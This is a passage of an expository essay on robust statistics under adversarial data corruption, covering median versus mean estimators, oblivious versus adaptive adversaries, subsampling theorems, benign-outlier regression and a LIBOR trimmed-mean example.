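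For a very large standard normal sample, the same budget again moves the mean by 0.1. To move the median to a point m, the attacker raises every value between 0 and m to m, together with a sliver of values just below 0, so that slightly more than half the data lies at m or above. The mean square of these changes must equal 0.1²:

∫₀ᵐ (m − x)² φ(x) dx = 0.01

The solution is m ≈ 0.42. The attacker changes only 16% of the values, none by more than about 0.42, and the median moves four times as far as the mean. The median is also the worse choice for larger budgets. For example, a root-mean-square change of 0.5 moves the mean by 0.5 and the median by 1.27.

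The table compares this attack with 10% Huber contamination, again in standard deviations of clean normal data.

| Estimator | Largest error, 10% of values bad and of any size | Largest error, root-mean-square change of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | no limit | 0.10 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Clipped score, k = 1.14 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.14 | 0.42 |

The ranking in the last column is the reverse of the ranking in the column before it. However, the trimmed mean and the clipped score are compromises that do almost as well as the mean against small changes and limit the damage from outliers.

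Lai and Bayraktar derived the score with the smallest adversarial influence among those whose ordinary influence stays below a chosen cap. Like Huber's, it is flat in the tails, but its slope declines gradually to zero instead of dropping at a cutoff. For normal data and a cap of 1.72, its adversarial influence is 1.064. Huber's clipped score with the same cap (k = 1.48) has an adversarial influence of 1.078, so a score designed in 1964 against gross errors is nearly optimal here too. The trade-off between the two influences becomes severe only as the cap approaches 1.25, the ordinary influence of the median.

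Attacks on every record are possible in practice. Goldblum and colleagues describe a method that alters every image in a data set so that models trained on it perform badly. They suggest that a social media company could use the method on users' pictures to stop competitors from training on them.

### Attacks on a finished model

An attacker without access to the training data can still cause wrong answers by controlling the inputs to a finished model. NIST calls this an evasion attack, and lists control over the training data and control over the inputs as separate capabilities. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs, and face-recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames.

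Perfect training data does not protect a classifier against an attacker. Suppose each message has 10,000 independent features with standard deviation 1. Each feature averages 0.05 in harmful messages and −0.05 in harmless ones. The best rule adds up the features and flags the message if the total is positive. The total averages 500 for harmful messages and −500 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 100, so the rule misclassifies about one message in 3.5 million.

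An attacker who lowers every feature of harmful messages by 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation, brings their average total to −500, the same as for harmless messages. The rule then catches only about one in 3.5 million of the disguised messages. The attack would work just as well if the statistician knew both averages exactly and ε were zero.

A theorem about contaminated training data limits the error in the estimated averages, and here that error is zero. The assumption that fails is that the data the model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Barreno and colleagues regard this failure as the central difficulty of learning under attack.

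### Suppliers who misreport

Some wrong data come from people who decide whether to report honestly based on how the data will be used. Suppose five laboratories measure the same quantity and get 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12. Each trusts its own result and wants the published figure to be as close to it as possible.

If the published figure is the mean, honest reports make it 6. The laboratory that measured 12 can report 42 instead, which raises the mean to 12. The laboratory that measured 2 has just as much reason to report a value that is far too low.

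If the published figure is the median, honest reports give 5, and no laboratory can gain by lying. The laboratory that measured 12 is already above the median, so a higher report changes nothing, and a report below 5 would pull the result further from 12. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the laboratories below the median. The laboratory that measured 5 already has the result it wants.

Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Hervé Moulin (1980), in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness*, identified all such rules for people who each have one favorite outcome and like others less the further they are from it. If the rule uses only the reported favorites and treats everyone alike, it must be the median of the reports and some numbers fixed in advance. The usual median of an even number of reports, which averages the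 middle two, isn't strategyproof. With reports of 2, 4, 6 and 12 it gives 5, and the supplier whose favorite is 6 can get 6 by reporting 8. Publishing the lower of the middle two removes the incentive to misreport.

Huber's formula can't describe this situation, because ε is fixed before the statistician picks an estimator. Here the share of false reports depends on the estimator. All five reports could be false if the statistician uses the mean, but nobody has a reason to report falsely under the median.

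Moulin's result is about people who report the outcome they want, so it guarantees honest measurements only if each supplier wants the result to match its own measurement. If a company pays the laboratory that measured 5 to push the figure up, the laboratory can report 12, and the median rises to 7.

### The reply: a different budget

Defenders of worst-case reasoning answer that none of this counts against their method, because Huber's neighborhood, the set of distributions that the formula allows, is only one of many possible choices. They say a statistician who expects different behavior should choose another neighborhood and look for the estimator with the best worst-case performance over it.

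Lai and Bayraktar's theory is itself an example, since it assumes the most harmful change within a budget. The classical setting is the limiting case as p goes to zero, where the budget counts the altered values and ignores how far each one moves. The same approach can be applied to attacks on finished models. NIST lists randomized smoothing among the more promising defenses. This method takes the model's most common answer over many randomly disturbed copies of an input, and Goldblum and colleagues explain that it comes with a certificate that changes to the input up to a certain size won't alter the answer. The median's protection against misreporting is also a worst-case guarantee, since it holds whatever the other suppliers report.

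The alternative is to model what the attacker wants and prepare for that, but the defense can then make mistakes if the attacker behaves differently. Dalvi and colleagues' adjusted filter is designed for spammers who use the disguise that takes the least effort. Barreno and colleagues observed that when a spammer doesn't use a disguise, the adjusted filter misjudges some messages that the original filter got right. A worst-case bound can't fail in this way because it also covers lazy attacks.

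The reply is logically correct, but it makes everything depend on the choice of neighborhood, and small differences there can change which estimator is best. If no single value may move by more than 0.1, the worst-case change is exactly 0.1 for all four estimators in the table. None of them falls when a value rises, so the largest increase comes from raising every value by 0.1, which raises each estimate by 0.1. The mean is the worst of the four under one budget, the best under another, and tied with the rest under this one.

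A spot check of the records helps to choose among these budgets when the errors are accidental. With an attacker, the choice depends on who has access, how hard changes are to make and which changes someone would notice. An attacker who learns which budget the defender chose can also make changes that it doesn't cover. For example, 10% contamination moves the median by only 0.14, but an intruder with write access can move it by 0.42. The clipped score is safer when the defender doesn't know which kind of attack to expect, since its worst errors are 0.17 and 0.12. Neither figure covers an intruder who both plants outliers and adjusts the remaining records.

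## Whether it matters that the attacker has seen the data

An intruder who can write to a database can usually read it too, whereas Huber's adversary has to act before the sample is drawn. If a guarantee against Huber's adversary also held, with a modest amount of extra data, against an adversary who has seen the sample, the older and simpler theory would cover intruders too, and keeping the data secret would hardly matter.

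### What each adversary knows

An oblivious adversary may know everything that an adaptive one knows except the sample. To define the difference precisely, Blanc and Valiant assign a penalty ρ(x, y) to changing an observation from x to y. The penalty is zero if the observation is left unchanged and infinite if the rules forbid the change.

The adaptive adversary sees the clean sample x₁, …, xₙ and may turn it into any y₁, …, yₙ that satisfies:

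(ρ(x₁, y₁) + … + ρ(xₙ, yₙ)) / n ≤ 1

The oblivious adversary replaces the clean distribution F₀ with another distribution G, and the sample consists of independent draws from G. The adversary may choose any G for which each draw x from F₀ can be paired with a draw y from G so that the expected value E[ρ(x, y)] is at most 1.

If every change costs 1/ε, the adaptive adversary can replace up to a share ε of the observations, which is strong contamination. The oblivious adversary can choose any distribution within total variation distance ε of the original. Other costs give other models, such as one in which deleting a value costs 1/ε and every other change is forbidden.

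Some adversaries fall in between. Under malicious noise, the adversary sees earlier observations but not later ones. The oblivious adversary of Canonne and colleagues fixes its bad points in advance but may coordinate them with one another, whereas Huber's bad values are drawn independently. In regression, *oblivious* instead means that the contamination does not depend on the predictor values, as in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) reports that consistent estimation is possible under such contamination even when most of the data are bad.

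For the median, seeing the sample makes almost no difference. Replacing a tenth of standard normal data can shift the median by 0.25, and with 1,000 observations an adversary achieves that shift on average whether or not it sees the sample. The standard deviation of the contaminated median across samples is 0.040 if the adversary sees the data and overwrites the 100 lowest values, and 0.041 if it moves the lowest tenth of the distribution before the draw. The difference is small because an adversary that knows the clean distribution already knows where the low values will be.

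### A rule that looking defeats

In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) asked whether the two adversaries are always so close. They described the difference as one of word order. An estimator withstands the oblivious adversary if, for every allowed distribution, it succeeds on most samples. It withstands the adaptive adversary if, on most samples, it succeeds for every allowed change. The second condition is harder to meet because the adversary can choose a different corruption for each sample.

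An adversary who has seen the data can sometimes control a result that an adversary who hasn't seen it can barely affect. For example, one simple rule accepts a sample of coin tosses if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 50,000 tosses of a fair coin, it accepts about 1% of the time. If ε = 0.001, an oblivious adversary, who hasn't seen the tosses, can only move the chance of heads to somewhere between 0.499 and 0.501, which leaves the acceptance rate at about 1%. An adaptive adversary, who has seen them, can count the heads and change at most 50 tosses, a fraction ε of the sample, to make the rule accept every time.

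Nobody would use this rule, but it shows that an algorithm that withstands the oblivious adversary may need modification to withstand the adaptive one. The open question was whether a suitable modification always exists and how much more data it needs.

### Averages and added points

Blanc and colleagues settled two cases. The first was statistical query algorithms, which need no modification beyond rounding the averages they rely on.

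Take a function with values between −1 and 1, and let an adaptive adversary push its average over the sample as high as the rules allow. If one clean observation had been different, the highest average the adversary could reach would differ by at most 2/n. A quantity that depends so little on each observation is nearly the same in almost every large sample. On average it can't be higher than an oblivious adversary could make it, because drawing a sample, corrupting it and then picking one of its values at random is just a way of drawing from one of the allowed distributions. Under strong contamination, the chance that the adaptive adversary beats the best oblivious one by s or more is therefore at most:

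e^(−ns²/2)

This is 0.7% for s = 0.1 and 1,000 observations, and about four in a million for s = 0.05 and 10,000 observations. The amount of data an algorithm needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of averages it uses. Every algorithm Blanc and colleagues knew of with a proven guarantee against adversarial noise could take this form.

In the second case, the adversary can only add points. The equivalence then holds for every algorithm, provided that the statistician collects a larger sample and, after the adversary has corrupted it, runs the algorithm on a random part of it. The proof uses the fact that the points available to the adversary do not depend on the clean sample. There are too many possible sets of added points to check one by one, but a random part of the data rarely includes the same added point twice. So for any set of added points, some set made of a few distinct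 points, each copied many times, does about as much harm, and there are few enough of these sets to check.

This argument fails for removals, since the effect of deleting a record depends on the record's contents. Blanc and colleagues conjectured that random subsampling would work for removals too. They also proved that if any modification works for a given algorithm, subsampling also works, using at most about the square of the number of observations the modification needs.

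Subsampling also repairs at least one algorithm that people might use. Deng and others had shown that a method for choosing the relevant variables in a regression, based on the Lasso (which sets many coefficients to zero), often picks the wrong ones when an adversary sees the data before adding points, but picks the right ones when the adversary is oblivious.

### A test that needs a hundred times more data

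In 2023, Canonne and colleagues found a natural problem in which the adaptive adversary is strictly stronger. Each record has d variables, each normal with standard deviation 1, and the task is to decide whether the center is at zero or at least α away from it. With clean data, the usual test adds up the records as vectors and checks whether the sum is unusually long. This test needs about √d/α² records, whereas estimating the center to within α takes about d/α².

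Canonne and colleagues worked out how many records the best possible test needs under contamination, up to logarithmic factors:

Adaptive: the larger of √d/α² and dε²/α⁴

Oblivious: the largest of √d/α², dε³/α⁴, and the smaller of d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and dε/α²

Suppose ε and α are both about 1/√d, with ε somewhat smaller. The oblivious formula then gives about d^(3/2) records and the adaptive one about d², so if testing takes n records against an oblivious adversary, it takes about n^(4/3) against an adaptive one. For 10,000 variables, with ε and α near 1%, the requirement rises from a million records to a hundred million. In this case, testing the center against an adaptive adversary takes as much data as estimating it.

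The adaptive adversary gains its advantage by controlling the angle between the bad records and the good ones. If G is the sum of the good records and B the sum of the bad ones, the squared length of the total is |G|² + |B|² + 2G·B, and the last term depends on the angle between G and B. In d = 10,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/√d = 0.01, so bad records chosen in advance contribute little to that term. An adversary who has seen the good records can make it larger by tilting each bad record toward G.

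For example, suppose there are four million records with 10,000 variables and a true center of zero, and 0.5% of the records are bad. A real shift of 0.01 would add 1.6 billion to the squared length. Bad records of normal length that point in unrelated directions change the last term by about 60 million. If each bad record instead leans one standard deviation toward G, the last term adds 8 billion and the test gives a false positive. That lean is too small to detect in any single record.

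An oblivious adversary can still point all its bad records in one direction chosen beforehand, which makes B too long. Canonne and colleagues deal with this by splitting the sample. They look for suspicious directions in one half and remove records in the other half that lie far out in those directions. Filtering the whole sample at once would make the choice of good records depend on the bad ones, which would remove the advantage over the oblivious adversary.

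The adaptive adversary forces the larger sample even if it can only add records, so the gap doesn't come from removing good ones. But the test that needs fewer records against an oblivious adversary takes exponential time. Canonne and colleagues gave strong evidence that any fast test needs the larger number of records even against Huber's adversary, and they found a fast test that needs only that many against the adaptive adversary. Estimating a mean takes a sample of the same order against both adversaries, and the same appears to be true of covariances and linear regression.

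### Running the algorithm on a random part of the data

Blanc and Valiant proved the conjecture about subsampling for every kind of corruption their framework covers. Suppose an algorithm needs n records to withstand the oblivious adversary. The statistician collects a much larger number, m, and the adaptive adversary sees all m before corrupting the data. The statistician then runs the algorithm on n records picked at random from the m.

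The adversary knows every record but not which ones the algorithm will use, so attacks that depend on exact totals fail. In the coin example, a rule that reads 1,000 of the 50,000 tosses at random accepts about 2.5% of the time, as it would with 1,000 clean tosses, because only about one of the adversary's 50 changed tosses is in the sample. In the test of the center, the bad records lean toward the sum of all m good records, but the cosine between that sum and the sum of n randomly chosen good records is only about √(n/m), or 0.1 when m = 100n.

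The proof has to deal with the fact that an adaptive adversary can make the samples depend on one another, which an oblivious one cannot. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin and the adversary may change half of them. It can make every toss match whichever side is already ahead. Any two tosses then agree, and they are both heads half the time and both tails half the time. Independent tosses of a single coin can't produce this pattern, because a coin that can land on either side will sometimes give two different results. But choosing at random between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, then tossing only the chosen coin, does produce it, and each of those coins is an allowed oblivious corruption. Choosing at random among several corruptions does no more harm than the worst of them, so an algorithm that withstands all of them also withstands the mixture.

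Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, every adaptive adversary comes close to such a random choice among oblivious ones. Their proof fixes the values of some randomly chosen entries in the corrupted list. Once enough are fixed, the remaining entries behave almost like independent draws from a single distribution. If too many are fixed, that distribution may no longer be one the rules allow. Both errors are small only if the list is much longer than the set of fixed entries, which is why m has to be so large.

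### How much more data

The theorem guarantees success when m is of the order of:

n⁴(ln k)²/δ⁴

Here k is the number of values that an observation can end up with, counting its original one, and δ is the largest difference the statistician will accept between the probabilities of any result under the two adversaries. (Blanc and Valiant write d for k and ε for δ.)

Let n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. If the adversary can only keep or delete each record, k is 2 and the formula gives 4.8 × 10¹⁵ records. If it can replace a value with any 32-bit number, the formula gives 4.9 × 10¹⁸ records. These figures leave out a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

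Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant's example is estimating how many different values a distribution can produce. Suppose a shop's receipts carry customer numbers, all customers are equally likely to appear, and someone wants a rough count of the customers. With a million customers, a sample of 3,000 receipts almost certainly includes two with the same number, and an oblivious adversary who removes half the distribution can't prevent this. An adaptive adversary who may delete half the receipts can delete the duplicates. The remaining receipts look the same whether the shop has a million customers or a billion, unless the number of receipts is comparable to the number of customers. The required sample therefore grows from about n to about n².

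The table shows how many records each result calls for when 1,000 are enough against the oblivious adversary, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Problem or guarantee | Records against the adaptive adversary |
| --- | --- |
| Statistical query algorithms | 1,000 |
| Testing a normal center, hardest case | 10,000 |
| Counting possible values, half the data removable | 1,000,000 |
| General guarantee, removals only | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
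| General guarantee, any 32-bit replacement | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

The general guarantee may be far from the best possible, since the worst example in the table needs n² and the theorem requires n⁴. Nobody could collect a sample that large, so the theorem is useful in practice more for its method than for its formula. Blanc and Valiant suggest trying subsampling even when it is unclear which kind of contamination to expect.

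Subsampling makes the estimate less precise. The median of a million clean normal observations has a random error of about 0.00125 standard deviations, while the median of 1,000 of them has an error of 0.04. Since the median withstands the adaptive adversary anyway, discarding 99.9% of the data would add error without any benefit. Subsampling also depends on keeping the random choice of records secret. If the software always uses the same random seed, an attacker can work out which 1,000 records it will read and concentrate on those.

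### An infinite gap and a tiny one

The factor ln k in the formula grows with the number of possible values, and when that number is unlimited the equivalence can fail altogether. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, studied learners that know a class of distributions and must work out from a sample which member produced it. They found a class that can be learned from clean data. It can also be learned with error within a constant multiple of the contamination fraction when an oblivious adversary adds points, but no learner can guarantee this at any sample size when the adversary is adaptive. Their adaptive adversary adds the points that a deleting adversary would have removed from a sample of a different distribution, which makes the two distributions hard to tell apart.

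This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant, because the formula for m gives no finite answer when the number of possible values is unlimited, as it is for this class of distributions. Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived". Computers can store only a finite number of values, so k is finite in practice, but ln k is about 220,000 for a record with 10,000 variables of 32 bits each.

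The problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data is at the other extreme. Vallinayagam and colleagues proved in 2026 that seeing the sample helps the adversary in this problem about as much as a slightly larger contamination fraction would. For example, the sample size needed against an adaptive adversary at ε = 0.1 lies, up to constant factors, between the sizes needed against oblivious adversaries at ε = 0.095 and ε = 0.105. The same holds for any margin around ε, however narrow, with constants that depend on the margin but not on the two distributions.

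This holds because the best test against an oblivious adversary adds up clipped log-likelihood ratios. By changing one observation, an adaptive adversary can at most move its term in the sum from the upper clip to the lower one, or the reverse. The worst oblivious adversary already moves probability in this way. Seeing the sample only removes the risk that the adversary will have fewer observations to change than expected, and the margin is large enough to make up for that advantage.

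The result is less reassuring when a tiny change in ε makes the required sample size jump, because the sizes at ε = 0.095 and ε = 0.105 may then be far apart. If ε is small enough compared with the difference between the two distributions, neither adversary raises the required sample size by more than a constant factor. For two normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart, the proof covers contamination up to about 3%.

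### What a secret sample is worth

Canonne and colleagues suggested that keeping training data secret could be a partial defense against poisoning, but Blanc and Valiant concluded from their theorem that private data are not much more robust than public data. In principle, secrecy adds little protection, because an algorithm that is safe only while the data are hidden can usually be made safe without secrecy by using more data. But a clinic with 1,000 records can't collect the five quadrillion more that this could require, so secrecy may still help at real sample sizes.

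How much an intruder gains from seeing the data depends on the calculation. If the clinic wants a median or a few averages, an intruder who has read the records can do little more harm than one who knows only what such records usually look like. But if the clinic wants to count distinct patients by looking for repeated entries, only an intruder who has read the file can delete exactly the entries that matter.

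## What is gained by assuming benign outliers

The breakdown point is defined for bad values placed where they do the most harm, but accidental errors can fall anywhere. Donoho and Huber therefore proposed a second notion in 1983, stochastic breakdown, in which the bad values are placed at random. Statisticians call the worst-case notion malicious breakdown. The difference between the two is what an analyst gains by assuming that the bad values are accidental, and that gain disappears if the assumption is false.

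### Aimed and scattered errors

Huber also described a higher-dimensional version of the straight-line experiment with ten measurements at each end. It places the same number of measurements at each corner of a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. Ten corners with ten measurements each are enough to fit ten coefficients. As with the straight line, five bad measurements at one corner can make any method fail, so the highest possible breakdown point is 5 in 100. Least absolute deviations, which takes the median at each corner, reaches that limit.

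If the bad measurements instead fall at random among the 100, still all too high, the fit breaks only when at least five land in the same corner.

| Bad measurements out of 100 | Aimed at one corner | Scattered at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | always breaks | 1 experiment in 30,000 |
| 10 | always breaks | 0.7% of experiments |
| 15 | always breaks | 6% |
| 20 | always breaks | 24% |

If each error is also equally likely to be too high or too low, ten scattered errors break the fit in only about one experiment in 2,100. An analyst may reasonably accept 10% bad data in this design if they can assume the errors are accidental, but must otherwise stay below 5%.

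The same arithmetic applies to a simple learned classifier. Suppose a program has 10,000 labeled examples, ten in each of 1,000 categories, and gives every new item the majority label of its category. If random errors flip a tenth of the labels, the chance that at least one category has a wrong majority is about 14%. An attacker who also flips 1,000 labels, but flips six in each category they target, can make the majority wrong in 166 categories.

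The direction of the errors matters as well as their location. Xu, in *Sign-constrained robust least squares, subjective breakdown point*, considered a sample of 101 values in which each bad value is equally likely to be far too high or far too low. The median breaks only if at least 51 bad values lie on the same side. The probability of this is 2 in 100 billion with 55 bad values and 0.24% with 75. Data of this kind occur in geodesy, Xu's field, where records of how the ground moved in an earthquake yield two candidate planes for the fault. One of them is wrong, so half the data are bad from the start.

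Xu calls this breakdown point subjective, because it depends on what the analyst believes about the errors. The belief has to be quite accurate. With 75 bad values, the median breaks in about 10% of samples if 60% of the errors go upward instead of 50%, and in about 70% of samples if 70% go upward.

A median that hasn't broken may still be imprecise. With 75 bad values out of 101, its typical error is about half a standard deviation of the good data, compared with an eighth if all 101 were good.

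### Errors unrelated to the predictors

In regression, random signs can arise without assumptions about the direction of the errors. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 1,000 patients to a high dose, coded +1, or a low dose, coded −1. Each response is 2 hours times the code, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of one hour. A faulty recorder then adds 1,000 hours to 900 responses, regardless of dose.

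Dividing a patient's response by the code gives an estimate of the slope, whose true value is 2. If the record is faulty, the ratio is about 1,002 for a high-dose patient and about −998 for a low-dose patient, because dividing by the low-dose code reverses the sign of the error. The 900 bad ratios split almost evenly between these two extremes, and the 100 good ones lie in between, near 2. The median ratio falls among the good ones in all but about one trial in a thousand, and is typically off by 0.4 hours. Least squares averages the ratios and is typically off by about 30 hours.

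Pesme and Flammarion, in *Online Robust Regression via SGD on the ℓ1 loss*, give the general reason. Under the absolute loss, each observation pulls on the fit by its predictor value times the sign of its error. If the errors are independent of the predictors and the predictors average zero, these pulls cancel on average at the true coefficients, even if every bad error is positive. Huber's loss has the same property because it also caps the pull of a large error.

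The pulls cancel only on average, and bad observations add as much random variation to the total as good ones. But bad observations do almost nothing to correct a wrong fit, because moving the line slightly changes the sign of an error only if that error was small. The restoring force is therefore proportional to the clean fraction α. The fit settles where this force matches the random variation, which is of order 1/√n, so its error is of order 1/(α√n).

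For d coefficients and normal predictors, d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, proved that the Huber loss achieves

squared error ≤ C × d/(α²n)

where C is a constant and α is the share of errors no larger than 1. The bound holds once n exceeds a constant times d/α². It puts no limit on the size of the other errors, and α may shrink toward zero as the sample grows.

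Suppose that 90% of 100,000 responses are corrupted and there are ten coefficients. Then d/(α²n) = 10/(0.01 × 100,000) = 0.01, so the error is of order 0.1. The sample is roughly as informative as 1,000 clean observations. It contains 10,000 clean ones, but the analyst doesn't know which they are, which reduces the effective sample size by another factor of ten.

No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, as normal noise with a standard deviation of 10 illustrates. No estimator has an expected squared error below 100d/n for this noise. About 8% of the errors are smaller than 1 in absolute value, so α is about 0.08 and the rate d/(α²n) is about 157d/n, which is within a factor of 1.6 of that bound.

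Pesme and Flammarion reached the same dependence on α with a method that reads one observation at a time. For each observation, it shifts the estimate a small step in the direction that reduces the absolute error, and it reports the average of all the estimates. It doesn't need to know how much of the data is corrupted. The smaller a corruption is, the less it counts. One as large as the noise's standard deviation counts as 0.39 of an outlier, and one three times as large counts as 0.99.

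They tested the method on simulated data in which more than half of the responses were too high, a quarter of them by 1,000. It did almost as well as least squares fitted to only the uncorrupted points. In another experiment they raised the corrupted share from 80% toward 100%, and the method did about as well as a carefully tuned Huber loss. Because they generated the errors independently of the predictors, these experiments support the theorem but can't show how often real errors satisfy its condition.

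### The same trial with an intruder

An intruder who can see the doses can add 1,000 to the high-dose responses and subtract 1,000 from the low-dose ones. The altered ratios are then all near 1,000, so changing the responses of 500 of the 1,000 patients breaks the median. According to d'Orsi and colleagues, when an adversary chooses the errors based on the data, the data determine a unique answer only if less than half of them are bad, and the estimation error goes to zero as the sample grows only if the bad share does too.

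An intruder who alters a tenth of the responses can raise the median ratio by 0.25, as in the earlier example with replaced values. The table gives the typical error of the slope in hours.

| Patients | 90% bad, unrelated to dose | 10% bad, unrelated to dose | 10% bad, chosen by an intruder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.044 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.014 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.040 | 0.0044 | 0.25 |
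| 10,000,000 | 0.0040 | 0.00044 | 0.25 |

In trials of more than about 2,500 patients, an intruder who corrupts a tenth of the data does more harm than a faulty recorder that corrupts nine tenths, and the intruder's damage stays the same as the trial grows. The pattern is similar with many coefficients. The best possible error against an adaptive adversary is of order ε + √(d/n), in units of the noise, and more data reduce only the second term.

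### Where the gain runs out

The cancellation needs predictors that average zero, so it doesn't protect the estimate of a baseline. In the trial, the response at a dose code of zero was known to be zero. If the analyst had to estimate it, the 900 faulty records would make the estimate about 1,000 too high, and nothing in the data would show that the other 100 were right. Estimating a baseline is the same problem as estimating the center of a list, where the limit on contamination is one half unless the errors are symmetric.

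The predictors must also be spread over many observations. If a drug was given to only 20 patients and 90% of all responses are bad, about two of those 20 are good, and no method could find them. D'Orsi and colleagues require that no combination of predictors have most of its weight on only on the order of d/α² observations, and they prove that some version of this condition is unavoidable. The ten-corner design violates it because each corner depends on only ten measurements, which is why it fails at 20% scattered errors although other designs work at 90%.

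A third limit is the number of observations per coefficient. Donoho and Montanari assumed that errors are symmetric and independent of the predictors, but the best-tuned Huber estimator still failed at 19% contamination with two observations per coefficient. By their formula, it fails at about 46% with five observations per coefficient and 61% with ten. Assuming benign outliers therefore helps little in a study with hundreds of variables and not many more subjects.

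### Bad values with ordinary noise

For a single mean there are no predictors to make the errors cancel, so the limit of 0.14 standard deviations at 10% Huber contamination still applies. But estimators can be consistent if the bad values have a restricted form.

In the mean-shift model, every bad value may have any center, but the noise around that center has the same distribution as for good values. For example, a laboratory that measures the wrong specimen gets a reading around the wrong center with the usual measurement noise. The model comes from work on testing many hypotheses at once, where most results scatter around one common center and the real effects scatter around others.

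This restriction rules out the contamination behind the 0.14 limit, which had bad values on only one side. A mixture of shifted normal curves always has some on both sides, because each curve extends in both directions.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use the restriction. Each observation is a center plus a draw from the same noise, so the observed distribution is the distribution of the centers, blurred by the noise. If the noise distribution is known, dividing the Fourier transform of the observed distribution by that of the noise removes the blur. With 10% contamination, at least 90% of the centers equal the true mean, which makes it possible to distinguish the true mean from any candidate too far from it.

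The cost depends on how thoroughly the noise blurs the centers. For one variable, a contamination fraction ε and a target error r, the number of observations needed is about:

- e^(c(ε/r)²) for normal noise, with c an unspecified constant
- at most of order ε²/r⁴ for Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak
- at most of order 1/r for noise spread evenly between −1 and 1

For ε = 0.1 and r = 0.01, the bound is about a million observations with Laplace noise and about 100 with uniform noise, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With normal noise, halving the target error raises the number of observations to roughly its fourth power, so if 1,000 observations are enough for one target, half that error takes about a trillion. The normal mean can in principle be estimated to any precision, but in practice the gain over Huber's model soon stops. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that some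 smooth noise distributions erase fine detail completely, so the error can't vanish however many observations there are.

For normal data with many variables and a known covariance matrix, *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) gave the first polynomial-time method whose error is close to the best possible.

### Whether the data can tell

An analyst can find evidence against the benign assumption in the data. If ten measurements in the ten-corner experiment are wild and five of them share a corner, random scatter is an unlikely explanation, because it produces such a cluster less than 1% of the time. In the dose trial, the analyst can check whether the huge errors go up for one dose and down for the other. Finding a pattern doesn't repair the estimate, since the corner still has five good values and five bad ones, but it gives the analyst a reason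 to look at the records.

Finding no pattern in the data is weak evidence that there was no attack. Suppose a very large file of adult heights is normally distributed with a center of 175 centimeters and a standard deviation of 7. An attacker who can replace a tenth of the entries can remove some heights below about 175.9 and add the same number above, chosen so that the file becomes a perfect normal sample centered at 176.76. Tests of normality can't detect the change, because an honest file from a slightly taller population would have exactly the same distribution. Replacing a tenth of the data can move the median by at most 1.77 centimeters, so the attacker can hide the attack completely while giving up less than 1% of the possible shift.

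Visible contamination, by contrast, can be nearly harmless. Anyone looking at the 900 responses near 1,000 would see that something was wrong with the recorder, and the slope was still recoverable.

The analyst can't settle the question from the data, so they have to ask how the errors arose. Motive is a poor guide to whether the theorems on regression apply. If someone sabotages the recorder before the trial assigns doses, the errors are deliberate but independent of the doses, so the guarantee for 90% corruption holds. A clerk who accidentally drops a decimal point makes a response ten times too large, so the error depends on the response and through it on the dose. If this happens to a random tenth of the patients in the dose trial, nearly all the bad ratios are too high, and the median ratio ends up about 0.13 too high in a trial of any size.

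Randomly assigning doses after the errors are fixed guarantees that the two are independent. Hiding the doses from whoever records the responses helps but doesn't guarantee independence, because a high response suggests a high dose. Similarly, the mean-shift model can describe someone who swaps specimens before the laboratory measures them, but not someone who edits the results afterward.

Where the original records survive, an analyst can also check a random sample of entries against them. If a tenth of the entries are wrong, a sample of 100 will miss all of them about once in 38,000 times, and the errors it finds will give some idea of whether errors depend on the dose. The check would not detect changes by an intruder who could also alter the originals to match.

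## How much damage is possible below the breakdown point

Below its breakdown point, an estimator's error is bounded but can still be expensive. A well-documented case is LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, for decades a benchmark for what banks paid to borrow from one another. LIBOR was a trimmed mean, and traders spent years trying to move it by hundredths of a percentage point.

### The arithmetic of LIBOR

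Each day the banks on a panel submitted the interest rates at which they thought they could borrow. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, described the calculation in its *Final Notice* (2012) fining Barclays £59.5 million for misconduct over the rates. The panel for US dollar LIBOR had 16 banks until February 2011. The data company Thomson Reuters checked the submissions for gross errors, dropped the four highest and the four lowest, and averaged the other eight. Euribor, the equivalent rate for the euro, had at least 40 banks on its panel, and its calculation dropped the highest 15% and lowest 15% of submissions.

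Four false submissions could not move the dollar rate outside the range of the honest ones, but five could move it by any amount. The breakdown point was therefore 5/16, or 31%.

Suppose the honest submissions run from 5.30% to 5.45% in steps of one basis point (0.01 percentage points). The table gives the highest rate that dishonest banks can produce if their honest submissions would have been the lowest.

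| Dishonest banks out of 16 | Highest possible rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.375% |
| 1 | 5.385% |
| 2 | 5.395% |
| 3 | 5.405% |
| 4 | 5.415% |
| 5 | no limit |

Trimming an enormous submission lets another number into the average, as with the typo in the sleep data. If the bank at 5.30 submits an enormous rate instead, 5.42 replaces 5.34 in the average, which rises by (5.42 − 5.34)/8, or one basis point. In general, one bank on a panel of 16 can raise the rate by at most an eighth of the gap between the fifth and thirteenth lowest honest submissions.

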